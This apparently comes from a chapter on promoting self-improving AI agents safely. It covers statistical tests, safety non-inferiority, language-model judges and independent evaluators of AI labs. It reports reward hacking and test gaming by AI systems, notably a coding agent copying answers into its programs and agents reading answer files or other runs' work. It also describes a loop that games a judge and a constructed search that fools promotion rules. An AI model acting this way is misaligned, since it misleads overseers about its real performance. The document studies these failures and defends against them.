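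If five promotions have occurred by round 100, there are about 71.5 million ways to place them among the earlier 99 rounds and 8⁵ ways to choose the winners, which makes 2.3 trillion possible histories. The budget falls to about 6 × 10⁻²¹ and the detectable gain rises to 6.9 points, so the candidate has to win 165 of the 200 disagreements. Five promotions have already improved the incumbent, and few candidates are that much better than it.

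The agent can avoid most of this penalty by screening its candidates on development data and submitting only one at a time. *K* is then 1, and a round counts only if it uses the evaluation set. On the fourth such test, after three promotions, the detectable gain is about 3.1 points.

Sun and colleagues used such screening in their main experiment, the search for forest-cover classifiers mentioned earlier. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The table gives the results of 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. "PACE-style" is an ordinary paired test at the 5 percent level, without PACE's betting or early stopping. "Bonferroni-style" divides the 5 percent among all 1,600 possible tests.

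| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates, if it beats the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE, with screening | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |
| REUSE, testing in every round | 1.0 | 0 | not reported |

The last two rows show how much REUSE depends on screening. Without it, REUSE promoted only one candidate per run, even fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule. The other rules did not screen their candidates, so the table can't show how well a simple paired test would do with screening.

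In a separate experiment with deliberately weak screening, Sun and colleagues measured the effect of the test itself. With the test, REUSE made 47 promotions in ten runs, none of them false, whereas there were six false promotions without it. The final systems were about equally good, however, so the false promotions did little lasting harm in that search.

REUSE's zero counts are also uncertain. Across both evaluation set sizes, REUSE made no false promotions out of 274 and the PACE-style rule made 7 out of 436. If the two rules had the same error rate, a split this favourable to REUSE would happen about 3 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues judged a promotion false if it brought no gain on 50,000 other examples. When two classifiers disagree on 5 percent of examples, that measurement has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so some promotions with almost no effect probably have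 the wrong label. The experiment uses only one dataset, and nobody has yet shown how REUSE performs with a stronger proposer or with agents that carry out long tasks.

REUSE also keeps a running guarantee of total progress by adding up a cautious estimate of the gain from each promotion. At the end of the 30 runs, this guaranteed an average of 0.92 points out of an actual gain of 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the original guaranteed 3.10 points, because that comparison needs only one allowance for luck instead of one per promotion. This is another reason to keep the original version of an agent for later comparisons.

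### Errors per decision or errors per run

ZayxShawn argues that controlling error in each decision is enough, and that correcting for the whole run does more harm than good. A standard correction requires the number of tests in advance and becomes so strict that it misses real gains. In the PACE experiments, a method that limits the share of false promotions across a run missed the planted improvement entirely when its error level was 1 percent. With only 20 test problems, that method gained 41 points, while PACE gained 58.

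The forest-cover results confirm this drawback. With 2,000 examples, the Bonferroni-style rule promoted nothing in 10 of the 30 runs. Most of the drawback disappeared with 10,000 examples, where the same rule gained 6.90 points, compared with 7.23 for the PACE-style rule. REUSE also removes the need to know the number of tests in advance, since its budgets cover a run of any length.

Sun and colleagues object more fundamentally that reusing the tasks undermines even the guarantee about a single decision. The coin-toss argument works only if the candidate doesn't depend on chance features of this particular set of tasks. By round 100, the agent has used 99 earlier results from the same tasks to build its candidates, so a candidate no better than the incumbent may have more than a 5 percent chance of passing. ZayxShawn concedes that the guarantee doesn't cover this and relies on experiments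 to show that the effect is small.

The experiments so far support that. In each of the 200 forest-cover rounds, the PACE-style rule tested up to eight candidates and promoted at most one. If every candidate had been equal to the incumbent and their test results had been independent, at least one would have passed in about a third of the rounds, which would have led to about 67 false promotions per run. There were 4 across all 30 runs, probably because most of the proposed changes were clearly worse.

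A search that exploits the test could do much more damage. Sun and colleagues prove this by constructing one whose only feedback is promotion decisions. It attaches worthless changes to small real improvements, so that each promotion reveals which worthless change scored well by chance on the evaluation set. It then combines those changes into a single candidate that passes without being better. This works almost every time against a broad class of promotion rules unless they become stricter about as fast as REUSE does. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't show how strict a rule for pass-or-fail tasks has to be.

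Many promotions can be false even when every test keeps to its stated error rate. Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are real improvements. At the 5 percent significance level, its test promotes 80 of the real improvements and 45 of the other 900 candidates, so 36 percent of its promotions are false. At the 0.5 percent level, the same test on the same number of tasks promotes only 4 or 5 of the 900 but finds just 46 of the real improvements.

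Whether to limit the risk of a false promotion for each decision or across the whole run depends on how much harm a false promotion would do and how easily the team can undo it. If the repair agent's developers can restore an old prompt in minutes, and they regularly compare the incumbent with the original version, they can accept a few false promotions and should limit the risk for each decision. If one false promotion could cause lasting harm, the guarantee has to cover the whole run, and the team will have to use more tasks or miss some improvements.

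An unsupervised agent that searches for anything that passes should also face the stricter kind of rule, because it could find the weakness that Sun and colleagues deliberately constructed.

### Proving that a candidate is no less safe

So far the developers have asked whether the candidate is better. On safety they usually ask only that it be no worse. If they use the same test for this and approve the candidate whenever they find no significant difference, almost any candidate will pass a small test, because small tests detect few differences.

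Suppose the incumbent edits files outside the project in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and the candidate does so in 6. If these mistakes fall on different tasks, a paired test on 1,000 tasks would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. If promotion required only that the test find no significant difference, the candidate would pass about three times out of four despite making the mistake three times as often. A team could raise the candidate's chance of passing by testing on fewer tasks.

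The developers should instead assume that the candidate is unacceptably worse until tests show otherwise. This requires a non-inferiority margin for safety, like the one they set earlier for the quality of cheaper versions. Stockfish's tests for removing code work in a similar way.

The earlier formula for the number of tasks also applies here, with the margin in place of Δ. To show that a cheaper repair agent's solve rate is at most 1 percentage point lower, the developers need about 6,500 tasks if the two systems perform equally well. With their 1,000 tasks, they could only rule out a loss of more than about 2.5 points.

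Testing for rare but serious failures requires smaller margins and therefore many more tasks. Suppose both systems make forbidden edits in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and the team would accept at most 1 more per 1,000 from the candidate. The team would need about 25,000 tasks for an 80 percent chance of showing that the candidate is within that margin. Even if the candidate makes no forbidden edits, the team needs about 3,000 tasks to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

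A test needs fewer tasks if they tempt the agent to break the rule. If the incumbent breaks it on 10 percent of such tasks, about 500 of them are enough to rule out a rise of more than 5 percentage points in the candidate's rate. The team then has to judge what a 5-point rise on these tasks would mean in ordinary use, which the test doesn't measure.

A candidate that has to pass both a quality test and a safety test doesn't need a stricter threshold on either. An unsafe candidate still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the safety test, however it does on the quality test. But good candidates fail more often. If a good candidate has an 80 percent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes both only 64 percent of the time, so each test needs more tasks than it would alone.

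## Can the developer or the candidate itself be trusted to run the test?

A sound promotion rule can still give the wrong answer if the results are biased. Suppose the repair agent's developers check the 45 tasks that only the incumbent solved and drop four where the grader rejected a good repair by the candidate. That leaves the candidate with 60 wins to 41. Two equally good systems would give the candidate a lead that large only about 4 percent of the time, so it now passes at the 5 percent level. If the developers had checked the candidate's 60 wins as carefully, they might have found five where the grader rejected a good repair by the incumbent. Dropping those too would make the result 55 to 41. A lead that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time, so the candidate would fail.

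Each correction is right and nobody meant to cheat, but the developers looked for mistakes only where the result disappointed them. People who test their own system make many choices like this, such as whether to repeat a run after a timeout or when to stop testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a similar problem in the US government. A 1993 law required federal agencies to set goals and measure their own performance, and when politicians tried to link the results to budgets, agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet.

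### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that improves itself may write the tests as well as the candidate. Suppose the repair agent misreads a discount for "ten items or more" as one for more than ten. It writes a repair with that rule and tests it on orders of nine and eleven items. Both tests pass, because the agent built the same misunderstanding into the repair and the tests.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far such tests can mislead. They asked language models to write programs that play five Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests, and the model could rewrite both over ten rounds. The researchers then scored the final program in 30 games that the model never saw. These games behaved a little differently, for example by sometimes repeating the program's previous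 action.

Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games, making 35 in total. Every program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, yet 15 played worse than random button-pressing. All five of GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests, but one scored zero in the submarine game Seaquest, where random play scores 68, and another lost every point in Pong.

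Six of the 15 are Pong programs that had learned nothing and lost by the maximum of 21 points, which is hardly worse than random play, which loses by 20.7. The models also had no information about how the hidden games would differ, so part of the gap would remain even if someone else had written the tests under the same assumptions.

Other programs learned to play and then lost the skill. In one run of Breakout, a game of hitting bricks with a ball, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The program passed almost all of its own tests throughout the run.

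Guo and colleagues tried two rules for keeping the tests reliable. One let a model strengthen its tests but never weaken them, and the other required each candidate to beat a trivial player. Under either rule, four of six models ended with a lower Breakout score than they did with no rule. A model can still add strict tests of situations that rarely arise, and a program that beats a trivial player may still be worse than the program it replaces.

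There is also a mathematical limit on what any rule can do with weak evidence. Let α be the chance of rejecting a sound candidate and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how differently the evidence turns out for sound and harmful candidates. Suppose 95 percent of sound candidates pass the agent's tests and so do 90 percent of harmful ones. If a pass or a fail is the only evidence, TV is 0.05 and the two error rates add up to at least 95 percent. Promoting everything that passes, for instance, rejects 5 percent of the sound candidates and accepts 90 percent of the harmful ones. With a test that only 20 percent of harmful candidates pass, the sum could fall to 25 percent. The limit applies to anyone's tests, so an outside test helps only if it separates good candidates from bad ones better than the agent's own tests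 do.

### SEAL's hidden comparison

Guo and colleagues propose the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps writing tests and using them to find faults, but those tests no longer determine what gets promoted. Each round works as follows.

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. SEAL runs the new program and the incumbent on a fixed set of hidden games, which are separate from those used for the final score.
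3. It accepts the new program if its score is no more than a set tolerance below the incumbent's.
4. If the program fails, SEAL restores both the old program and the old tests.
5. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted or rejected the program.

On Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score for all six models, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 with Gemini-3-Flash and from 7.4 to 15.2 with GPT-5.5. In 12 comparisons on three other games, it did better in nine, tied in two and did worse in one. It couldn't supply a skill that the models never found, and even the best Pong program lost by an average of 4 points.

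To see whether secrecy mattered, Guo and colleagues repeated the Breakout runs but told the agent the hidden scores after each rejection. Five of the six models scored worse and one scored the same. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro dropped the most, from 35.1 to 12.7. Each score is an average of only three runs, and Doubao's runs varied widely, so its drop could be partly luck. If revealing the scores made no difference, all five would fall by chance about 3 percent of the time.

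These runs didn't control how many candidates each method tried, but a smaller comparison with four models did. It added a method that also restores the old version after a failure but relies on the agent's own tests.

| Method | Average final score | Average drop from the run's best score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Restore the old version if the agent's own tests fail | 13.9 | 0.5 |
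| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 |

SEAL gained 7.7 points, but the agent's own tests with rollback gained 6.2, about 80 percent as much. This weakens the claim by Guo and colleagues that an agent that writes its own tests also needs an outside check. In the larger experiment, however, GPT-5.5 scored only 7.2 with the same rollback method, less than half of SEAL's 15.2. These results leave the benefit of the hidden comparison uncertain, but being able to return to the old version fairly clearly helps.

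SEAL can also choose the wrong program. In one run, it replaced a program because another scored higher in the hidden games, 14.2 points to 12.7. In the final evaluation, the replacement averaged 13.8 points and the original averaged 17.6. SEAL then rejected the next 19 candidates, so the worse program stayed. Even an independent test makes mistakes when it uses too few games, and the earlier calculations for one-bit replies show how many tasks a guarantee needs.

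The tolerance in step 3 also lets small losses add up over many promotions, so a team that adopts SEAL still needs its comparison with a fixed early version.

### Agents that can see the answers

An agent that can't change the test may still be able to read it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a real task from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program has to use a rough speech transcript to identify which verses someone recited, find where each verse begins and ends, and recognise recordings that contain no recitation. The score adds up the errors in all three jobs, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

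Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three attempts of up to an hour or 30 experiments. They could edit their program but not the scoring software. In the first study, they were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked with, and the list of failures included the correct verses.

Both agents invented much the same method. Claude Code refused to write special cases for single recordings and stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. Codex carried on and reached 0.007, partly by copying answers into its programs, which the instructions did not forbid. Each program contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, and one checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned its answer.

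For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues kept 107 recordings hidden and removed the correct verses from the failure list. They told both agents about the hidden recordings and ran each attempt in a fresh copy of the project. Codex's programs no longer contained any memorised verse numbers. Because the researchers made these changes together, nobody can tell which one stopped the memorising.

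Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Codex's general method also worked better on the hidden recordings. Its average error in finding and splitting verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. On the full score Codex did worse, at 0.251, because one of its programs mistook ordinary speech for recitation. Only two hidden recordings contained no recitation, so that one mistake added 0.5 to the program's score. An agent that games a visible test may still have built a good method, and a developer needs the hidden test to find out.

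The researchers needed fresh copies because the agents had found information they weren't meant to have. One Codex run read earlier results and another agent's unfinished solution through the project's shared history. Two Claude Code runs saved advice for "future runs" in the agent's long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts from the second study and repeated them.

Agents can still help improve a test they don't control. Both agents independently reported that one recording seemed to have the wrong answer, and the researchers checked and agreed. The repair agent could report suspicious tasks in the same way, as long as the custodian decides what to do about them and checks the tasks the agent won as well as those it lost.

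### Language models as judges

Some qualities are hard to test with a program, such as whether a repair is readable or an explanation of a contract clause makes sense. Developers often ask a language model to judge these because it costs far less than asking an expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running automated loops that rewrote prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment, and used language models as judges.

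The judges tended to reward code that looked tidy. One gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. Another program contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and the judge praised its error handling as defensive. In contract review, a judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon, although the agent had correctly flagged an illegal three-year term.

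Optimizing a system for the judge's approval can make such errors much worse. One of Wahi's loops detected that the judge passed explanations more often when they used certain legal terms, and it instructed the agent to include those terms in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent found no more real problems than before.

In another case, the loop was revising the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to human ones. It replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's replies and recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the human ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken prompt.

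Wahi tried four rounds of better instructions for the code judge, without success. Making the judge write its reasons before its score did help, since a judge that gives the score first tends to invent reasons to fit it. Exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 23 to 28 of the 54 programs (42.6 to 51.9 percent), though the original instructions had already reached 25. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run and a model had produced the reference ratings for 39 of the programs, but changing the order takes almost no effort.

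Wahi concludes that a judge should advise and that fixed checks should make the final decision. The system rejects a change that breaks a mechanical rule, even if the judge approves it, and undoes a change that lowers the measured pass rate. Wahi counts 13 changes that these checks stopped over about 50 rounds. The judge had approved six of them, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The count also includes the broken prompt, although Wahi says a person caught it after the loop had promoted it.

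In one set of 47 contract tasks, agents scored 100 percent by opening files that contained the answers. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1 percent. One task happened to have a faulty answer that no honest analysis would produce, so the perfect score revealed the cheating. As a further safeguard, Wahi now deliberately includes tasks that are impossible to pass honestly.

The evidence that the full system produces improvements is weak because the holdouts are tiny. Most contain four to eight cases, so a single case changes the pass rate by at least 12 percentage points. The largest contains 19, and the pass rate on it rose by 10.5 points, which means two more cases passed. If the old and new versions differed only on those two cases, there would be a one-in-four chance of seeing that result even if the versions were equally good.

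Every agent and judge in these experiments also came from one family of models. Wahi cites earlier research that found models favour their own writing, so a judge related to the candidate may be biased towards the candidate's work. The repair agent's team could use a judge from another developer to assess readability, hide which system wrote each repair, and use the tests to check correctness.

### What makes an outside evaluator independent

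A developer can avoid grading its own work by asking another organisation to do it, just as a team can ask outsiders to build its comparator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise and should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company's other two conditions are access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

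An evaluator's access, choice of tests, freedom to publish and financial independence can each fail separately. An evaluator with full access to the repair agent learns little about the agent's safety if the developers choose all the tests. An evaluator who can choose the tests but needs permission to publish may find a serious fault that customers never hear about. An evaluator who depends on the developers for next year's income has a reason to go easy on them, even if the contract guarantees every other freedom.

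Funding is the hardest of these to fix. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough that one contract may not matter much to it, but a small evaluator could depend on one to survive.

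Evaluators also need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. This exposed them to the weaknesses of language-model judges despite their independence from OpenAI.

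### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR had earlier reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

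A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The METR details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The Apollo details come mainly from its own announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Mother Jones.

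| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever it considers infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
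| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the withheld categories | OpenAI selects the staff |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputed redactions | METR may say publicly whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

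METR's access at Anthropic is broader, and the company fixed the limits in advance, which makes it harder for the company to withhold something because it turns out to be embarrassing. But METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Reuters reports that Anthropic has two lower levels of access, and that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which is on the lowest, needs the company's approval to publish.

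OpenAI has more evaluators, each with a narrower task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce has less reason than OpenAI to defend those tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI itself describes this examination as less extensive than METR had proposed.

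Goodfire's role is the least independent. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. An organisation that helps fix a model is partly judging its own work when it evaluates the result.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes. But if an employee told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test, and no record of it existed, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

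OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, who says the arrangement falls short of that promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

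### Why developers set limits

Developers have real reasons to restrict evaluators. Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and details of its training and computing are commercially sensitive. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when an evaluation really needs it.

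Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion. Company staff might watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators might have to agree not to work inside two companies at once. The limit on working inside two companies seems reasonable, and METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers. Having staff watch the evaluators could do more harm than good, since employees may not raise concerns while a manager's representative is listening.

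The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a company trained its model with a reward that encourages deception, for example, the details would interest both its rivals and the public. Secure hardware like that used in the double-blind pilot can protect weights and test questions, but it can't determine what an evaluator may write about a training method.

Reuters' sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, and that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

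Agreeing on redactions in advance seems the fairest compromise, provided evaluators can say where the redactions are and whether they change the conclusion. A neutral third party could also read disputed passages. Without one, readers have to decide whether to believe a company that says a passage is a trade secret or an evaluator who isn't allowed to explain why it matters.

### Contracts that stop buyers from testing

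A buyer is often better placed than the developer to test a system on the work it will do, and usually has no stake in making it look good. But some contracts forbid such testing. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that was about to license a new AI platform when it noticed a clause prohibiting any "test or review" of the system. The vendor removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations, which suggests the clause may have been standard wording that other customers sign without noticing.

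US federal agencies have more protection. Under government guidance, they should make sure their contracts let them test and monitor the AI systems they buy. Ho and colleagues warn that a later administration could withdraw this protection because it rests on executive guidance rather than a law passed by Congress.

A company that buys the repair agent should insist on the right to test each update on its own tasks before adopting it, to keep the old version if the new one fails, and to publish what it finds. The vendor could reasonably ask for time to fix a security flaw before publication. If the vendor allows no testing, the buyer has to rely on the vendor's own results.

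## What should be kept from candidates that fail?

Under the customary 5 percent rule, the repair agent's candidate fails and the incumbent stays in use. The developers should still keep the candidate, its results and the tasks it lost. Each lost task is a *counterexample*, a case on which the candidate fails despite its developers' claim that it was better, and the developers can run every later candidate on the same task. The rejected candidate may also be useful to build on later. In the earlier example with four combinations, the review step won only 2 tasks by itself but 37 once the agent could run the project's tests, so a team that had deleted the step would have had to reinvent it. The developers also need to know how many candidates failed so that they can account for the chance that one passes by luck.

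### What a useful record contains

For the rejected review step, the record could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Hash of the prompt, harness and settings, with the dated model version | Someone can run the same agent again |
| Parent | Hash of the version the developers changed | Later readers can trace inherited changes |
| Predicted effect | "The review will correct mistakes in drafts and win at least 15 more tasks in 1,000" | Nobody can adjust the explanation afterwards |
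| Tests run | Versions, dates and number of runs | Readers can tell a failed test from one the team skipped |
| Compared with | Hash of the incumbent, run on the same day | The result has a fixed meaning |
| Results | The outcome on every task, including 60 wins and 45 losses on the holdout | Others can recalculate the statistics |
| Related attempts | Seven other review prompts, tried only on development tasks | Readers can allow for a lucky winner |
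| Reason for rejection | A chance result of 8.6 percent, where the rule allowed 5 | The team can reconsider if the rule changes |
| Decision | The person or program that applied the rule | Someone can answer questions about it |

*Regimes* keeps much of this automatically. Its improvement loop adds every diagnosis, proposed edit, test result and decision to a log that it never rewrites. It also stores the model's replies, so anyone who has them can replay a run exactly without calling the model again.

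In an early run, an edit to the prompt raised accuracy by 0.18 on the 50 development questions but by only 0.04 on the 100 held-out questions. The edit contained examples that suited particular development questions, such as one about counting weddings. The loop had saved only the total score, so nobody can tell how strong the evidence for the held-out gain is. The edit might have won 4 held-out questions and lost none, which would happen by luck about 6 percent of the time, or won 14 and lost 10, which would happen by luck 27 percent of the time. Later runs saved the result for each question.

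Another run promoted too many candidates, accepting six of 14. Five of the six were prompt edits, with held-out gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 questions in 100, but the final agent answered only one more question correctly than the original. *Regimes* says each gain was measured against the previous version, and attributes the small overall gain to later edits reworking the same questions. That explanation is doubtful, because gains measured this way should still sum to the overall gain, apart from noise.

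The agent scored about 79 when each new edit was removed, close to the original's 78. The loop therefore seems to have compared each edit with something like the original agent, so an edit could pass even if it undid most of an earlier gain. A record of the exact comparator would have shown whether this was the case.

*Regimes* suggests requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping when gains level off. The stopping rule would help, but 2 points is a weak threshold for 100 questions. The last edit won 7 questions and lost 6, and with those 13 disagreements the difference in scores has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

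### When an update breaks what used to work

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the term *negative flip* for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They give the example of photo software that makes fewer mistakes after an update but mislabels photos it used to label correctly. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) credits Bansal and colleagues (2019) with observing that such errors can damage trust even when average performance improves.

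An update can raise test accuracy while causing more failures for users. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mention a voice assistant that suddenly misunderstands a common request. If an update to such an assistant fixes 30 of 1,000 different test phrases and breaks 10, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. But if the 30 fixed phrases make up 1 percent of users' requests and the 10 broken ones, which include "set a timer", make up 4 percent, the share of requests that fail rises by 3 percentage points.

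In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips in small language models that anyone can download. The table shows four of their results.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers the old model got right | Of these, wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27.4%) |
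| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +9.2 | 1,075 | 45 (4.2%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

On the 3,000 exam questions, the Qwen update fixed 520 wrong answers and broke 274 right ones. Many of those 274 were probably lucky guesses by the old model, since the models had to answer without reasoning first and the losses were concentrated where the old model was unsure. The same update brought a similar gain in school mathematics with far fewer losses, so a team can't tell from the overall gain how many right answers an update broke. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more losses when the overall gain was small, but Sheng and Lu's results don't follow that pattern on every test.

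The two studies also calculate the rate differently. Sheng and Lu divide the losses by the number of answers the old model got right, while Yan and colleagues divide them by the total number of cases. The repair agent's 45 losses give a rate of 6.4 percent by the first method and 4.5 percent by the second.

Some negative flips happen by chance. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice with different random starting values. Both versions scored 78.3 percent, but their results differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If each version was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 percent of all images without improving overall accuracy.

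An agent's results can vary even when nobody changes it. In *GUI-HARVEST*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran agents that operate a computer through its screen three times on each task. Depending on the model, 11.8 to 20.4 percent of tasks had at least one complete failure and at least one run that earned some credit. Some of the repair agent's 45 losses may therefore disappear when its developers rerun both versions.

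Developers who train their own models can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right. This cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of images and raised the error rate only from 30.3 to 30.5 percent.

Another option is to keep the old model and send it the requests on which the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 percent of requests in three cases. Only one showed a clear overall gain, of about three problems in 164, and they had chosen the signal used to predict failures after seeing the results.

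### A test suite built from past failures

A *regression suite* is a set of tests that developers rerun on each new version to check that old abilities still work and old failures haven't returned. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed suite of core tasks and past failures. Developers would run it whenever they change the model, the prompt, the way the system searches documents, or a large part of the documents. The tests check the new answers for specific problems, such as a false statement or a leak of private data, so the wording can differ from the old answers.

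*Regimes* includes a good counterexample, the question "How many times have I worn my new black Converse?", to which the correct answer was six. The agent got it right until it received a promoted prompt with an instruction to always use the most recent value for questions labelled as updates to earlier information. This question had that label but required counting. Because the developers know the cause, they can add related tests, including some where the most recent value is correct, such as "Where do I live now?" If they kept only the original question, they might fix its answer and break the answers to those others.

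Requiring candidates to pass every old task would block almost all of them. If a sound candidate solves each of 45 old tasks 90 percent of the time, it has a 99 percent chance of failing at least one. Except on tasks where a failure could cause severe harm, the team can instead run each task several times and limit how far the candidate's average may fall below the incumbent's.

A suite also costs more to run as it grows. *CASPER* (2026) groups related cases and first runs the groups that a change is most likely to affect. This finds some failures sooner, but the team should still run the whole suite before promoting a candidate, because agents are poor at predicting what a change will break.

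### Weaker versions as parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of earlier versions. A new version can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent if it still works and can edit code. When the system chooses which version to modify next, it favours those with high scores and few descendants, but it can also choose weaker ones. Its success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent, and some of the best version's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

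A search that kept only the best version so far would have discarded those ancestors. The repair agent's team could use an archive in the same way without exposing customers to weaker agents, because using a version as a parent doesn't promote it. But an archive leads to more candidates, and each one that reaches the holdout is another chance for a lucky pass.

GUI-HARVEST restores the current harness after a rejection but keeps a record of what it tried. In one task, the agent had to change the name on a browser profile to Thomas. It typed the name correctly in all three runs, but in two it declared the task finished while the text field was still open for editing, so the change didn't take effect. GUI-HARVEST found similar mistakes in presentations and spreadsheets, and proposed a check that blocks the first attempt to finish while an edit may be unsaved. Before testing the check, it recorded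 a prediction that the agent would save or leave the field before trying to finish again. Three new runs of the browser task matched the prediction.

GUI-HARVEST records each attempt's code change, predictions, score changes, whether the predictions held, and the final decision. After a rejection, the agent that writes the edits must use this record to propose something materially different. The search ends after five rejections in a row. With the model Qwen3-VL-32B, GUI-HARVEST promoted 7 edits and rejected 18.

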